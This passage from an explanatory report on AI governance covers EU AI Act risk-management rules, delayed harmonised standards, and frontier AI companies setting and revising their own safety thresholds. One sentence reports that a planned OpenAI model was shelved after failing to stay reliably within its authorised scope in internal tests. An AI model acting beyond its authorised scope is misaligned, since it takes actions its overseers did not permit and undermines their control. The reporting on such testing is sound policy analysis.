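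Article 9 requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, but it doesn't give those groups a say in choosing the metrics. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider also checks that its own system complies, so one organisation can choose the measure, set the threshold and judge the result. Public authorities can investigate afterwards.

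### Standards that are still unfinished

*Harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are meant to supply some of the missing detail. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities assume it has met the matching legal requirements unless there is evidence against it.

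The first of these standards for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 12 July 2026 as its adoption date and 14 October as the date it takes effect as a harmonised standard. EN 18286 sets requirements for the provider's process, not for the system's performance.

The standard closest to Article 9, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is at an earlier stage. The draft went out for comment in May, and the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité still lists it as under development, along with the first part of a standard on trustworthiness. The finished standard is unlikely to set one failure rate for uses as different as marking exams and ranking emergency calls.

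Both the standards and the law have been delayed. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that in October 2025 the standards bodies agreed to skip the final vote on delayed drafts that got a positive response in the comment stage. Comments from that stage would go into the next version. A patients' group with a good objection to a threshold might therefore get an answer only after companies had started using the standard. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the drafting committee warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus.

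The membership of that committee also matters, because its experts fill gaps the legislators left. According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant questioned the Commission in January 2025 about the committee's mix of experts and the standards bodies' rules on transparency.

Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The delay gives the committee time to finish, but until the new dates providers can sell these systems without meeting Article 9.

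### AI companies that set their own thresholds

The companies that build the most capable language models decide for themselves which abilities would be dangerous, how to measure them, and what to do when a model crosses a threshold. A company can therefore change a rule that becomes inconvenient. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

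A serious argument for Anthropic's change is that a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But every company in the race can make the same argument, which is a reason to have somebody outside the race set the threshold.

A company can also apply its own standards, even to its own disadvantage. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The decision shows that internal tests can stop a release, but customers can't learn from it how reliable the model would have had to be, or whether OpenAI would decide the same way next time.

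Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could make such decisions easier to check. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to this in September, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. The evaluators might see the training data and failed tests, which would answer the objection that outsiders know too little. Their independence would still depend on who pays them, who can dismiss them, and whether they may publish findings the company dislikes.

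California has made companies' own rules partly enforceable. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish how they set their thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they use outside assessors. The Act as signed doesn't set the thresholds or require an outside audit, but the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. A developer can still weaken a threshold if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.
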